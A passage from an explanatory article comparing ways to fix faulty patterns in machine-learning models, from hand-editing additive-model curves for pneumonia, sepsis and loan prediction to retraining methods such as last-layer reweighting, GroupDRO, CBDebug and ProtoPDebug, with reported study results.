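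The predicted probability of death also rose suddenly by 4.89% between ages 86 and 87. The team replaced this jump with a gradual rise from 81 to 87 so that patients just below it wouldn't miss out on care. Caruana and colleagues had suggested that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, or that the jump might be an artefact of the model, and the edit doesn't establish which explanation is right.

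### Editing the sepsis model

The second model was trained on the records of 26,564 children at a large hospital. It predicted whether a child should be treated for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. But its training labels recorded whether doctors had treated each child, so the model learned from their past decisions, including any mistakes.

This time a physician on the research team made the edits, after discussing them with three other researchers:

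| Part of the curve | What looked wrong | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature around 96°F | Higher risk than at 95°F | Straight line from 95 to 96.5°F |
| Temperature of 103–104°F | A dip in risk | Flattened |
| Temperature of 104–105.5°F | Several small dips | Made increasing |
| Breathing rate more than 21 below normal | Lower risk as breathing slowed | Flattened |
| Breathing rate 7–40 above normal | Risk going up and down | Made increasing |
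| Systolic blood pressure more than 15 below normal | Lower risk as pressure fell | Raised to a constant 0.38 |

Two of these edits show what clinical knowledge can add. The team suspected that the dip at 103–104°F came from doctors waiting to see whether fever medicine worked, which could delay treatment beyond the period the model covered. For fast breathing, the physician removed only the fluctuations and kept a plateau between 8 and 28 breaths above normal, which a tidier straight line would have erased. Many children in that range have asthma or bronchiolitis, a common lung infection, and are unlikely to need sepsis treatment.

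The blood pressure edit depended more on value judgments. Only 19 of the 5,000 children in the sample had readings more than 20 below normal, and the team thought such readings were mostly measurement errors. Raising the score would cause some false alarms, but the physician considered a missed case of sepsis much worse. For the same reason, the team kept a sudden rise in risk at very high blood pressure, although those readings were probably errors too. Wang and colleagues say they would make different edits for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

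Someone has to decide how many false alarms are worth one missed case, because the training data doesn't contain the answer. Acting on that decision doesn't always require an edit, since the hospital could lower the model's alarm threshold. That would catch more cases but cause more false alarms across all patients. Editing the curve limits the extra alarms to the readings that worry the physician.

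### Why a lower test score can be the intended result

In the invented example, the original model predicts that 8% of the asthma patients will die, which matches the hospital's records exactly. After the edit, it predicts about the average, 11%, so it is three percentage points off on a test set from the same hospital. But if doctors use the model to decide whom to send home, the relevant figure is 20%. The original prediction is 12 points too low and the edited one is 9 points too low, so the edit gives doctors a better basis for that decision even though it worsens the test result.

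Caruana draws the same distinction by who uses the model. The unedited pneumonia model would suit a health insurer, which wants to know how many patients die under current care, but it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

A harmful edit can also lower the score. Wang and colleagues expected almost any change to an optimised model to reduce its accuracy on the training data, and the 5,000 patients in their check came from that data. They thought the age edit would probably help the model with new patients, but they didn't test this. The drop of 0.0004 mostly shows that the edit affected very few people, not whether their new predictions are better.

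To find out whether the edits helped patients, researchers would need to compare patient outcomes when doctors use the edited model and when they use the original. No such comparison exists for either clinical example. Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for use in a large hospital and follow its performance over time, but they don't appear to have published any results. The clinical examples make a good case that experts can spot dangerous patterns, but they don't show whether correcting those patterns helps patients.

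### A later test in intensive care

Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) came closest to an independent evaluation in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*. They trained an additive model on 15,589 intensive care stays at a German hospital to predict which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving. Two senior physicians and the model's developer then reviewed its 85 curves and removed those they considered faulty.

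The review took four hours. The team found problems in 33 curves and removed 18 of them. Five of these described a blood-clotting test. The team could see from the patient counts drawn beside the curves that in 2019 the hospital had changed how it measured clotting, so what the model had learned from older patients no longer applied. But the team removed 10 curves because it couldn't interpret them, and only 6 because they contradicted medical knowledge.

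The effect on accuracy was mixed. Hegselmann and colleagues mainly used the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how many alarms are correct as the model catches more of the real cases. Higher is better, and guessing would give about 0.057 here:

| Model | Precision-recall area | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 80 curves for single inputs | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| The same 80 plus 5 for pairs of inputs | 0.113 | 0.646 |
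| After the experts removed 18 curves | 0.119 | 0.680 |

The experts improved the 85-curve model they were given. However, they removed all five pair curves, which by itself would have roughly restored the results in the first row. Their other 13 removals seem to have lowered the precision-recall area from 0.130 to 0.119. That drop may be due to chance, since it is only about half the standard deviation across five splits of the data (about 0.02). As with the pneumonia edits, a lower score doesn't prove that the removals were wrong, and Hegselmann and colleagues didn't measure patient outcomes either.

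Hegselmann and colleagues also noted weaknesses in the review. The team tended to invent explanations for curves without clear evidence, and they trusted the model more when they understood a curve less. Most curves had at least one of the problems to some degree, and Hegselmann and colleagues expected other reviewers to set the cutoff differently.

Reviewing every term also becomes impractical as models grow. Caruana and colleagues built another hospital readmission model with 4,456 terms, which would take more than 200 hours to review at the German team's pace. They suggest sorting the terms by importance, but a dangerous pattern that affects few patients could end up far down the list. Language models may help. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) found in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* that language models could describe the curves of additive models and point out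 suspicious ones.

### Whether editing makes people accept a model

Another argument for direct editing is that people may refuse to use a model they can't change. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict students' results on a maths test, with a bonus for accuracy. Participants could rely on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but 76% chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentile points. The second group also made smaller errors, because more of them used the model.

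People's preference for models they can adjust seems robust. In a replication, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), 73.9% of participants chose the model when they could adjust it, compared with 51.1% when they couldn't. Explaining how the model worked made little difference, as 63.9% chose it with an explanation and 60.2% without one. If doctors react the same way, showing them the model's curves won't be enough to persuade them to use it.

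But these participants changed individual forecasts, not the model, and they weren't experts. Evidence from business forecasting is closer to model editing. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews studies in which control over the choice of model and its settings could make users more satisfied and less likely to adjust the forecasts later. People were often good at avoiding the worst model, though they didn't always pick the best one.

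Acceptance is also weak evidence that the edits are good. In another experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, 71% of participants chose the model when they could adjust it by 10 points, and 68% did when they could adjust it by only 2. A hospital could probably win its doctors' trust by letting them make edits that do almost nothing, and perhaps edits that do harm.

### When experts disagree about one curve

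Wang and colleagues also watched seven data scientists use GAM Changer on a model that predicted whether people would repay a loan. Four worked in finance, two in healthcare and one in media. All of them already used additive models and had come across patterns that made no sense, and most had been fixing these by changing the inputs. For two of them, such patterns were a legal problem, because US lenders must give rejected applicants a reason, and a strange curve in the model can produce one that makes no sense to the applicant.

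All seven participants gave the tool the top rating for enjoyment, but they had volunteered through the website of a library for building such models, so they may have been keener on the idea than most. One still worried about how easy the tool was to misuse: "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want."

The curve for debt-to-income ratio shows how this might happen even when everyone means well. The predicted chance of repayment rose as the ratio went from 0% to 3%, stayed level until 8%, and then fell. So the model gave people with almost no debt a lower score than people with a little. The study's task list suggested raising the score for the lowest ratios. Five participants thought the original pattern made sense, because people with almost no debt may have little experience of repaying loans. They still disagreed about what to do:

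- Two raised the score anyway. One thought other inputs, such as the number of open accounts, would account for inexperience. The other didn't want to punish people for having no debt.
- One was uncomfortable with raising it and would have asked finance experts first.
- One kept the rise and smoothed out small bumps that looked like noise.

The first reason doesn't hold for an additive model, because editing the curve for debt leaves the curve for open accounts unchanged. The curve for open accounts can't make up for the lost information unless someone retrains the model. The second reason is about fairness, and more knowledge of lending wouldn't settle it. Both participants made the same edit, and it became part of the model whether or not the reason behind it was sound.

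The case for direct editing is strongest when the expert knows a specific fact that the data leave out, such as where the asthma patients were treated. People often used these tools for other reasons, such as a dislike of bumpy curves or a view about who deserves a loan. One of the seven participants preferred not to edit by hand at all and to keep retraining the model until it learned the expected pattern, because this seemed more "objective".

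## The case for changing the data or the training instead

The data scientist who wanted to keep retraining the loan model could reasonably have argued that correcting the data or the training objective improves every model developers train afterwards. Switching off a drain detector in one network doesn't change the X-rays it was trained on, so the next model trained on them will probably learn to use drains too.

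A training procedure is also easier to justify than a hand edit. Another team can run it again with different starting weights, or on another hospital's X-rays, and see whether the result holds. A hand edit depends much more on who reviewed the model, as the disagreements over the loan curve showed. Someone still has to choose the procedure, but they can write down their choice before seeing whose predictions it changes.

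Changing the data can be as simple as collecting more X-rays of untreated patients or deleting gendered words from a set of biographies. Other fixes keep the data the same and change how the model learns from it.

### How small corrections can fail to add up

Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, tested what happens when people improve a model one decision at a time. They recruited 25 people with some training or experience in machine learning. Each worked on a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The model classified film reviews as positive or negative, using about 6,460 words and short phrases as inputs, and had been trained on 400 reviews.

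Participants judged whether each of 56 of the most informative words was relevant. For each word, the tool showed the model's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) with and without it, measured on another 100 reviews. If a participant rejected a word, the tool removed it and retrained the model.

The average participant removed 28 words. F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the 100 reviews used for feedback, but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on 2,500 new ones. The fall wasn't statistically significant, so the edits may have done no harm, but they didn't help. Even for participants who ended up with a better model, the score went up and down along the way, and Wu and colleagues found nothing in these participants' choices that explained the success.

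The feedback was probably part of the problem. Removing a single word typically moved the displayed score by 0.04 to 0.05, which is a lot for one input among thousands. Much of that movement was probably chance, since the tool tested each version on only 100 reviews. A participant who followed the score would have been fitting the model to those reviews.

Wu and colleagues then simulated 97,200 editing sessions with different texts, classifiers and ways of deciding, and again found no significant improvement on new data. In the few cases where editing helped, the model was poor to begin with and stayed uncompetitive. They suggest that people spend their time judging the quality of the training data and analysing the model's errors.

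However, none of the models were neural networks, and the new reviews came from the same source as the training reviews, so a spurious word would have been just as useful in the test as in training. The study is good evidence that people struggle to raise ordinary accuracy by hand, but it doesn't cover cases like that of the asthma patients, where the expert knows something that the records omit.

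People also seem to struggle with the numerical part of editing. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, asked 14 students to write and revise rules for predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. Most preferred their own rules to a more accurate one supplied by the researchers, but many were still unhappy with their rules' accuracy after several rounds. They often didn't know where to set a threshold, such as the blood pressure that counts as high. In a later study with 43 people, software that adjusted the thresholds and structure of users' rules let them make fewer edits in less time. That fits having people say what should matter and using training to set the numbers.

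### Retraining only the last layer

The cheapest automatic remedy, deep feature reweighting, replaces only the final layer. For the chest X-rays, it would work like this:

1. Train the network as usual, then freeze everything before the final layer.
2. Sort a set of X-rays into four groups by diagnosis and by whether there is a drain.
3. Discard X-rays at random from the larger groups until all four are the same size.
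4. Train a new final layer on the X-rays that are left.

Suppose the set has 500 X-rays of collapsed lungs, 400 with a drain and 100 without, and 500 of healthy lungs, 100 with a drain and 400 without. A lung is collapsed in 80% of the X-rays with a drain and 20% of those without, so the drain is a strong clue. After step 3, each of the four groups has 100 X-rays and both figures are 50%. The drain no longer predicts anything by itself, so the new final layer has to rely on the lungs. In the toy network, this could both shrink the drain's weight and raise the weight on the lung edge. The radiologist, editing by hand, needed a mask and then retraining to do the same.

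Last-layer retraining only works if the frozen layers have already learned real signs of disease, as they had in Kina and Petersen's network. It also needs enough examples from the rare groups. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, tested it with 1,000 images in which a spurious feature was strongly correlated with the label. On tissue images where the hospital of origin was a clue to cancer, it raised the average of the four groups' accuracies from 55.3% to 71.9%. On photographs of faces where a copyright tag was a clue to smiling, the average rose only from 51.3% to 53.0%. If the tag and the smile always go together, two of the groups are empty and the method can't run.

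### Reweighting groups or likely errors

Developers can also keep all the data and make some of it count for more. In the example above, they could count each X-ray from the two small groups four times. A stricter version, GroupDRO, trains the network to do as well as possible on whichever group is currently worst:

minimise max(L₁, L₂, L₃, L₄)

Here each L is the average error in one group. If the four errors are 0.1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, and the second and third groups are the small ones, ordinary training tries to reduce the average over all examples, which is 0.24, while GroupDRO tries to reduce the largest group error, which is 0.9.

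Just Train Twice does not require group labels in the training data. Developers train a first model, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and train a second model, giving those examples more weight. A first model that relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs will tend to miss them in patients without drains, so those patients' X-rays get more weight in the second round. But the errors will also include X-rays labelled with the wrong diagnosis, and giving those more weight teaches the second model mistakes.

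All three methods need the diagnosis for each X-ray, and they differ in how many drain labels they need:

| Method | Part retrained | Drain labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | Final layer | For the set used to retrain it |
| GroupDRO | Whole network | For all the training data |
| Just Train Twice | Whole network | For a small validation set, used to choose settings |

Hospitals rarely record whether a drain is visible, and nobody can label a spurious feature they haven't noticed. For text, software can now do some of the finding and labelling. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to suggest suspicious patterns and write each one as a small true-or-false test that a computer can run on any text. The system keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. It then rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the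 meaning, and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes.

That last check matters because a classifier may not use every pattern in its data. Of ten patterns in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, BERT relied on nine, while a similar model, RoBERTa, relied on six. The system uses the confirmed patterns to form groups for last-layer retraining. On a collection of online comments, this matched the 70.1% worst-group accuracy that developers had reached with hand-labelled groups. But a short program can find the word "never" in a sentence much more easily than it can find a chest drain in an X-ray.

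### Putting expert knowledge into training

An expert who knows that drains shouldn't matter can have developers add a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = prediction error + λ × (change in score per unit of drain)²

The setting λ determines how strongly training penalizes the model for responding to the drain. In the toy network, the drain's weight of 4 would add a penalty of 16λ, while a weight of 1 would add λ. RR-ClArC, one of the methods Bender and colleagues tested, applies this kind of penalty to a direction in the network's activations that represents the spurious feature. Developers can also impose other constraints, such as requiring that predicted risk never falls with age.

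Bender and colleagues' own method doesn't require anyone to name the spurious feature beforehand. An image generator alters a training image until the classifier's prediction changes. A teacher compares the two versions and decides whether the feature that defines the class has changed. If the generator only removed a copyright tag and the classifier stopped detecting a smile, the teacher rejects the change, and the altered image goes into the training data with its original label. Developers then retrain the classifier and repeat the process.

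The method did best in four of five tests, including three of the four shown here:

| Average group accuracy (%) | Squares | Faces | Tissue | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.1 | 51.3 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| Automatic image variations | 54.9 | 63.1 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| GroupDRO | 61.3 | 56.3 | 72.6 | 79.2 |
| Last-layer retraining | 52.1 | 53.0 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.6 | 68.7 | 81.3 | 79.8 |
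| Counterexample teaching | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.7 | 83.9 |

The squares are artificial images in which a classifier should judge the brightness of a small square and ignore the background. The follicle images come from a real task in toxicity testing, where a program has to tell growing egg follicles from dormant ones by their layers of cells. Growing follicles are also usually bigger, so a classifier can do fairly well by judging size.

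To check that the teacher's knowledge mattered, Bender and colleagues tried a random teacher that accepted or rejected each image by coin toss. On the squares, this reduced the classifier to guessing, while a human teacher improved it. But a random teacher also adds many wrong labels to the training data, so the automatic image variations are a better guide to what extra images can do without a teacher. They helped much less than the human teacher did.

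The human teacher worked only on the squares. In most of the other experiments, the teacher was a second network trained on data without the artificial correlation. A hospital with such data could have trained its model on them directly. The results show how much correct answers can help, but not whether a radiologist could reliably give thousands of them.

### Pruning with known gene relations

Expert knowledge can also guide which connections a network keeps. Hossain, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning neural network models for gene regulatory dynamics*, developed a method called DASH for models that predict how the activity of genes changes over time. It alternates between training and pruning, and scores each connection by

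score = (1 − λ) × |learned weight| + λ × |strength of the known relation|

after putting the weights on a comparable scale. Suppose λ is 0.5. A connection with a weight of 0.2 and a known relation of strength 1 scores 0.6, while one with a weight of 0.6 and no known relation scores 0.3. DASH would remove the second connection first, although magnitude pruning would remove the first.

Hossain and colleagues chose λ by testing different values on held-out data. On breast cancer data, DASH's networks matched laboratory evidence about which genes regulate which others with a balanced accuracy of 95.7%. A leading pruning method that used no biological knowledge scored 49.7%, about the same as guessing (50%), but its prediction error was the same as DASH's.

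The chosen λ was 0.995, so the map consisted almost entirely of biologists' prior knowledge. On yeast data, the best setting gave more weight to the data, and DASH reached 88.4%, compared with 79.2% for pruning by prior knowledge alone. DASH tolerates some errors in that knowledge, but Jonas Fischer, one of its developers, told the Max Planck Institute for Informatics that seriously flawed knowledge can bias the model.

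### Real pathways against random ones

Many biomedical networks are trained from the start with a mask that limits which connections they can use. Biologists group genes into pathways, sets of genes that work together on some function, and developers connect each gene only to the pathways it belongs to. The mask reflects decades of expert knowledge, but it also removes most of the network's connections, which can reduce overfitting even if the choice of connections is arbitrary. Developers can separate these two effects by comparing the mask with a random one that keeps the same number of connections, just as they can compare an expert's edit with a random edit.

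Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, ran this test on 15 published models. They replaced the pathway information with random associations, kept the number of connections the same, and ran each version 20 times. No random version did significantly worse, and three did significantly better, though by small margins. In one, AUC rose from 0.892 to 0.897. Where developers hadn't published their training settings, Caranzano and colleagues tuned them for the real pathways, which should have favoured those pathways if anything.

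The random versions also found many of the same genes. In a cancer model built with real pathways, 21 of the 100 most important features had known links to tumours, compared with 20 when the pathways were random. Without that comparison, a researcher could easily have taken the 21 as proof that the real pathways were helping.

That comparison doesn't show that sparsity itself helps, because both versions were equally sparse. Verplaetse, Passemiers and colleagues (2023), in *Large sample size and nonlinear sparse models outline epistatic effects*, included a fully connected network as well. They predicted inflammatory bowel disease from the genes of about 3,800 people:

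| Connections from genes to the next layer | AUC |
|---|---|
| All connections | 0.743 |
| Real pathways | 0.758 |
| Random, equally sparse | 0.759 |
| Average of 100 random sparse networks | 0.774 |

In this case, the sparsity produced the gain and the biological knowledge added nothing measurable. One reason may be that the pathway database covered only a third of the genes. Verplaetse and colleagues connected all the others to a single dummy neuron, so the mask contained no biological information about most of the genes.

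The choice of random mask also matters. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026), a study of networks modelled on the wiring of a fly's brain, explains that a fair control should usually match the number of connections each neuron has, as well as the total. Caranzano and colleagues did this, but Verplaetse and colleagues describe matching only the totals. A random mask made that way is unlikely to send two thirds of the genes to one neuron.

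Few developers seem to test whether the biological knowledge itself improves their model. According to the review *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, 54 of the papers it covered compared their model with a network that used no biological knowledge, but only 22 compared it with another biologically informed design. A biologically informed model could outperform an ordinary dense network entirely because it is sparser.

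Biological knowledge can still help when it is supplied as training targets or input features. *VANDAM* (2026) describes a model of DNA sequences that learns to predict biological properties of each region and also receives biological features as inputs. Pre-training on the real properties gave AUCs 3.4 and 4.7 points higher than pre-training on two kinds of meaningless targets, averaged over eight tasks. In a second training setup, replacing the input features with random numbers lowered AUC by 3.9 points. These targets and features gave the model information it could learn from, whereas a pathway mask only limits which inputs it can combine.

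The random-pathway results should also caution people who edit models, because a mask that makes sense to experts may work no better than an arbitrary one. But the pathway masks came from general databases and weren't meant to fix a known fault. Switching off a drain detector is a much more specific intervention, and these tests provide little evidence about whether it would work better than switching off a random unit.

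### The reply from those who favour editing

Supporters of editing can point out that retraining on the same biased data may bring the fault back. Last-layer retraining leaves the drain detector in the network, so if someone later retrains the final layer on ordinary hospital records, the detector's weight will probably grow again. A stored mask can keep that weight at zero during later final-layer training. But if developers retrain the whole network, the mask may no longer match the drain detector, in which case the expert has to start again.

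Balanced data may also be impossible to get. To correct the asthma pattern by reweighting, developers would need records of asthma patients with pneumonia who didn't receive intensive care. Hospitals had few of these, and no one could ethically create more by withholding care. Generated counterexamples wouldn't help either, because the teacher would have to supply the correct outcome for each imaginary patient.

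Retraining a large network can be expensive, but retraining only its final layer usually isn't. In another of Bender and colleagues' tests, last-layer retraining raised average group accuracy from 70.6% to 73.6% while the other layers of a large pretrained model stayed frozen. Access to data is often a harder problem than cost. A hospital that buys a model may receive its weights without the training X-rays, and it may have too few labelled X-rays of its own to balance the groups. It could still mask a final-layer feature, although it would need some X-rays to find the right one and check the result.

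## The case for marking the fault and retraining

A radiologist can be sure that a chest drain isn't evidence of a collapsed lung without knowing how much weight a network should give the lung edge. Supporters of marking the fault want the radiologist to point out the drain and a training algorithm to set the new weights.

Developers can also use the radiologist's objection to get the drain labels that methods such as GroupDRO need. If the network contains a drain detector, the detector's activations differ between X-rays with and without a drain, so once someone has found it, developers can use those activations to label the whole training set.

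### How CBDebug turns an objection into weights

Enouen and Galhotra built CBDebug around this idea, for concept bottleneck models. An expert looks through the model's concepts and marks those that shouldn't affect the answer. The expert doesn't have to mark any individual images. After deleting the marked concepts from the final layer, CBDebug does the following:

1. It records how strongly each marked concept responds to each training image.
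2. It gives more weight to images that go against the pattern the expert objected to.
3. It alters some of the images that fit the pattern, without changing their labels.
4. It retrains the model on the weighted and altered images.

The weights come from a method called permutation weighting. CBDebug makes two datasets. The first pairs each image's activations for the marked concepts with its true class. The second contains the same activations and classes, but with the classes shuffled, so that they have nothing to do with each other. CBDebug then trains a small classifier to tell which dataset a pair came from. If η is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the shuffled data, the image's weight is

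u = η / (1 − η)

For η = 0.2, u is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the image counts a quarter as much as usual. For η = 0.8, u is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

The set of 1,000 X-rays used earlier to explain last-layer retraining shows why this works. Half of them show a collapsed lung and half show a drain, so shuffling the diagnoses would put about a quarter of the X-rays in each group:

| Group | X-rays | Share of real data | Share of shuffled data | η | u | Weighted total |
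|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed, drain | 400 | 40% | 25% | 0.38 | 0.625 | 250 |
| Collapsed, no drain | 100 | 10% | 25% | 0.71 | 2.5 | 250 |
| Healthy, drain | 100 | 10% | 25% | 0.71 | 2.5 | 250 |
| Healthy, no drain | 400 | 40% | 25% | 0.38 | 0.625 | 250 |

After weighting, the drain no longer predicts the diagnosis, and no X-rays have to be discarded. The method can also handle several marked concepts at once, using their activations directly instead of sorting images into groups.

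Real activations are less accurate labels than these. Enouen and Galhotra report the average weights that one user's choices produced on the Waterbirds photographs. The last column below shows what the formula would give if the background labels were perfect:

| Group | Training images | Average weight | Weight with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird on land | 3,498 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Land bird on water | 184 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
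| Water bird on land | 56 | 7.1 | 14.7 |
| Water bird on water | 1,057 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The weights favour the right groups, but only about half as strongly as they should. With the weights applied, about 39% of water birds appear on land, up from 5%, while about 88% of land birds still do. The background therefore remains a clue to the type of bird, although a weaker one.

Very large weights on a few rare images can make training unstable, which is why CBDebug also alters images. The probability of altering an image is

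p = ((u_max − u) / (u_max − u_min))^γ

where u_max and u_min are the largest and smallest weights, and γ is 2 in most of the tests. If the weights run from 0.25 to 4, CBDebug always alters an image with a weight of 0.25, alters one with a weight of 1 in 64% of cases, and never alters one with a weight of 4. A photograph of a water bird on water might have some bamboo added to it but keep the label "water bird". The model then sees water birds together with things that usually appear behind land birds.

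### The test with six users

Enouen and Galhotra tested CBDebug on two types of model, PIP-Net and Post-hoc CBM. PIP-Net's concepts are small image patches that it learns from the training photographs. Post-hoc CBM's concepts are words and phrases, such as "beach" or "hooked seabird beak", which it scores with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Besides Waterbirds, they used MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs in which an indoor or outdoor setting is a clue to the animal.

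Six computer science graduate students marked concepts for all four combinations of model and dataset. CBDebug then retrained the whole of PIP-Net but only the final layer of Post-hoc CBM. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across training runs for the original models and across the six students for the rest:

| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
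|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 52.4 ± 2.0 | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 84.5 ± 2.2 |
| Removal alone | 74.4 ± 2.2 | 55.0 ± 2.6 | 13.9 ± 15.8 | 73.9 ± 15.0 |
| Removal, then ordinary retraining | 72.5 ± 1.0 | 53.3 ± 2.1 | 33.2 ± 6.4 | 84.4 ± 2.7 |
| Reweighting without altered images | 74.2 ± 4.8 | 56.1 ± 1.3 | 55.6 ± 15.2 | 87.3 ± 1.8 |
| Altered images without reweighting | 75.5 ± 2.9 | 55.6 ± 3.3 | 25.9 ± 11.4 | 86.3 ± 4.5 |
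| CBDebug | 79.4 ± 4.3 | 57.3 ± 3.1 | 51.9 ± 16.2 | 89.3 ± 1.3 |

Removal alone helped PIP-Net slightly, which fits earlier work. *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (2023) describes people correcting the same type of network on fracture and skin cancer images by switching off unwanted patches. But removal alone badly damaged Post-hoc CBM. Enouen and Galhotra think this is because it used only about 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 for PIP-Net. If a model with few concepts has put most of its weight on "beach" and "forest", deleting them may leave little else. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the number of concepts in one model, and the two models also differ in other ways.

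CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy in all four cases, and average accuracy rose too. The 26-point gain for Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds is less impressive than it sounds, because random guessing would get about 50% in every group. Reweighting alone did slightly better there, but the standard deviations of about 15 points are too large to show which method is better. For PIP-Net on MetaShift, CBDebug beat simple removal by only 2.3 points, which is less than either method's standard deviation.

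The students often disagreed about what to mark for Post-hoc CBM, where their average agreement was only 51.4% on Waterbirds and 44.8% on MetaShift, compared with 97.9% and 82.4% for PIP-Net. Yet the results for CBDebug with Post-hoc CBM on MetaShift varied very little from student to student. Retraining may therefore work well even when the marking is imprecise, which would be an advantage over direct editing, where every choice stays in the model as the person made it.

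The test is weaker evidence of how well people find faults. The students weren't experts on animals, and they had read an explanation of shortcuts whose example was a wolf classifier relying on snow. The researchers had also added some suspicious concepts to Post-hoc CBM's list and told the students they had done so.

To test whether the students' marks helped, Enouen and Galhotra compared CBDebug with two automatic methods on PIP-Net. Just Train Twice brought no improvement. Learning from Failure, which trains a deliberately biased model and gives more weight to the examples on which that model does poorly, reached 75.4% on Waterbirds and 56.0% on MetaShift. CBDebug beat it by 4.0 and 1.3 points. A random-edit control would have been useful here too, in which someone marked the same number of concepts at random and CBDebug then retrained the model.

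### Feedback from a language model

Enouen and Galhotra also replaced the students with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI language model. They instructed it to call a concept spurious if it wasn't a physical attribute of the object and might correlate with the label only because of bias in the dataset. This made it easy to add two more datasets. In CelebA, a set of face photographs, gender is a clue to whether someone has blond or dark hair. In ISIC, a set of skin lesion images, things such as rulers and ink marks are clues to whether a lesion is malignant.

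All these results are for Post-hoc CBM. The first three columns show worst-group accuracy in per cent, and the last shows AUC:

| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | CelebA | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 84.5 ± 2.2 | 8.7 ± 0.9 | 0.39 ± 0.04 |
| Removal alone | 2.5 ± 1.1 | 79.6 ± 12.7 | 6.5 ± 9.1 | 0.42 ± 0.17 |
| Removal, then ordinary retraining | 38.0 ± 5.5 | 83.0 ± 2.2 | 22.2 ± 5.9 | 0.38 ± 0.06 |
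| Reweighting without altered images | 61.9 ± 15.8 | 84.1 ± 5.2 | 53.3 ± 5.3 | 0.53 ± 0.05 |
| CBDebug | 58.3 ± 6.0 | 87.5 ± 2.8 | 51.3 ± 3.9 | 0.58 ± 0.12 |

The largest improvement was 42.6 points, on CelebA, but average accuracy there fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. The repaired model's five most important concepts for dark hair still included "granite", "mirror" and "house". On ISIC, CBDebug took the model from worse than guessing to slightly better than guessing, which is still far from accurate enough for clinical use.

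On the two datasets the students had also worked on, the language model's feedback led to similar results: 58.3% against 51.9% on Waterbirds, and 87.5% against 89.3% on MetaShift. That isn't surprising, since it takes no expertise to tell a bird from the beach behind it. The pneumonia model would be a much harder test, because asthma is a real attribute of the patient and a reviewer who followed the same instructions would probably have left it in.

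Enouen and Galhotra acknowledge that their results vary widely, especially for Post-hoc CBM, and warn that inaccurate or malicious feedback could cancel the gains. They also note that CBDebug treats a concept as spurious for every class or for none, so it can't directly fix a concept that is misleading for only some classes.

### Forbidding a concept

An earlier method, ProtoPDebug, does allow objections that apply to a single class. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of snow, which is useful for recognising winter scenes but irrelevant to whether an animal is a wolf.

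ProtoPDebug works on prototype networks, which compare parts of an image with stored examples, called prototypes, taken from the training images. The network might classify a bird by how closely part of the photograph matches a stored wing or beak. ProtoPDebug shows a person each prototype, along with the images that match it best. If the prototype has picked up something irrelevant, the person marks it, and ProtoPDebug adds that patch of the image to a list of forbidden patches. The person can also mark good patches to keep. The network then trains further on

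total loss = usual loss + λ_f × forgetting + λ_r × remembering

For each class, the forgetting term takes the strongest response of any prototype to a forbidden patch, then averages these values over the classes. If a class has two prototypes that respond to a forbidden blue square with strengths of 0.9 and 0.2, that class contributes 0.9. The remembering term rewards the network for responding to good patches, and the two λ settings control the weight of each term. Afterwards, the person inspects the new prototypes and repeats the process until there is nothing left to forbid.

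In a revised version of their paper, Bontempelli and colleagues tested this on photographs of five bird species that were easy to confuse because of their backgrounds. In each round, a new group of ten laypeople judged the patches, taking about six seconds per image and agreeing 96% of the time. Average F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.69. After the first correction, the network mostly stopped using the forbidden backgrounds but started using the sea as a clue to one species, so a single round of feedback wouldn't have been enough.

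They also tried it on chest X-rays, training on one pair of collections and testing on another. F1 for detecting COVID-19 rose from 0.26 to 0.54 after several rounds. But the feedback came from their own lab. The first version of the paper also reports a test set of 597 positive and 1,147 negative images. If the F1 score refers to the COVID-19 class, calling every image in that set positive would have given 0.51.

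ProtoPDebug did much worse when Enouen and Galhotra tested it on PIP-Net. Its worst-group accuracy was 71.6% on Waterbirds and 52.4% on MetaShift, no better than the original model's. One reason may be that they appear to have used only one round of feedback. They also used a different network and a different measure, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict.

### Redrawing where a network looks

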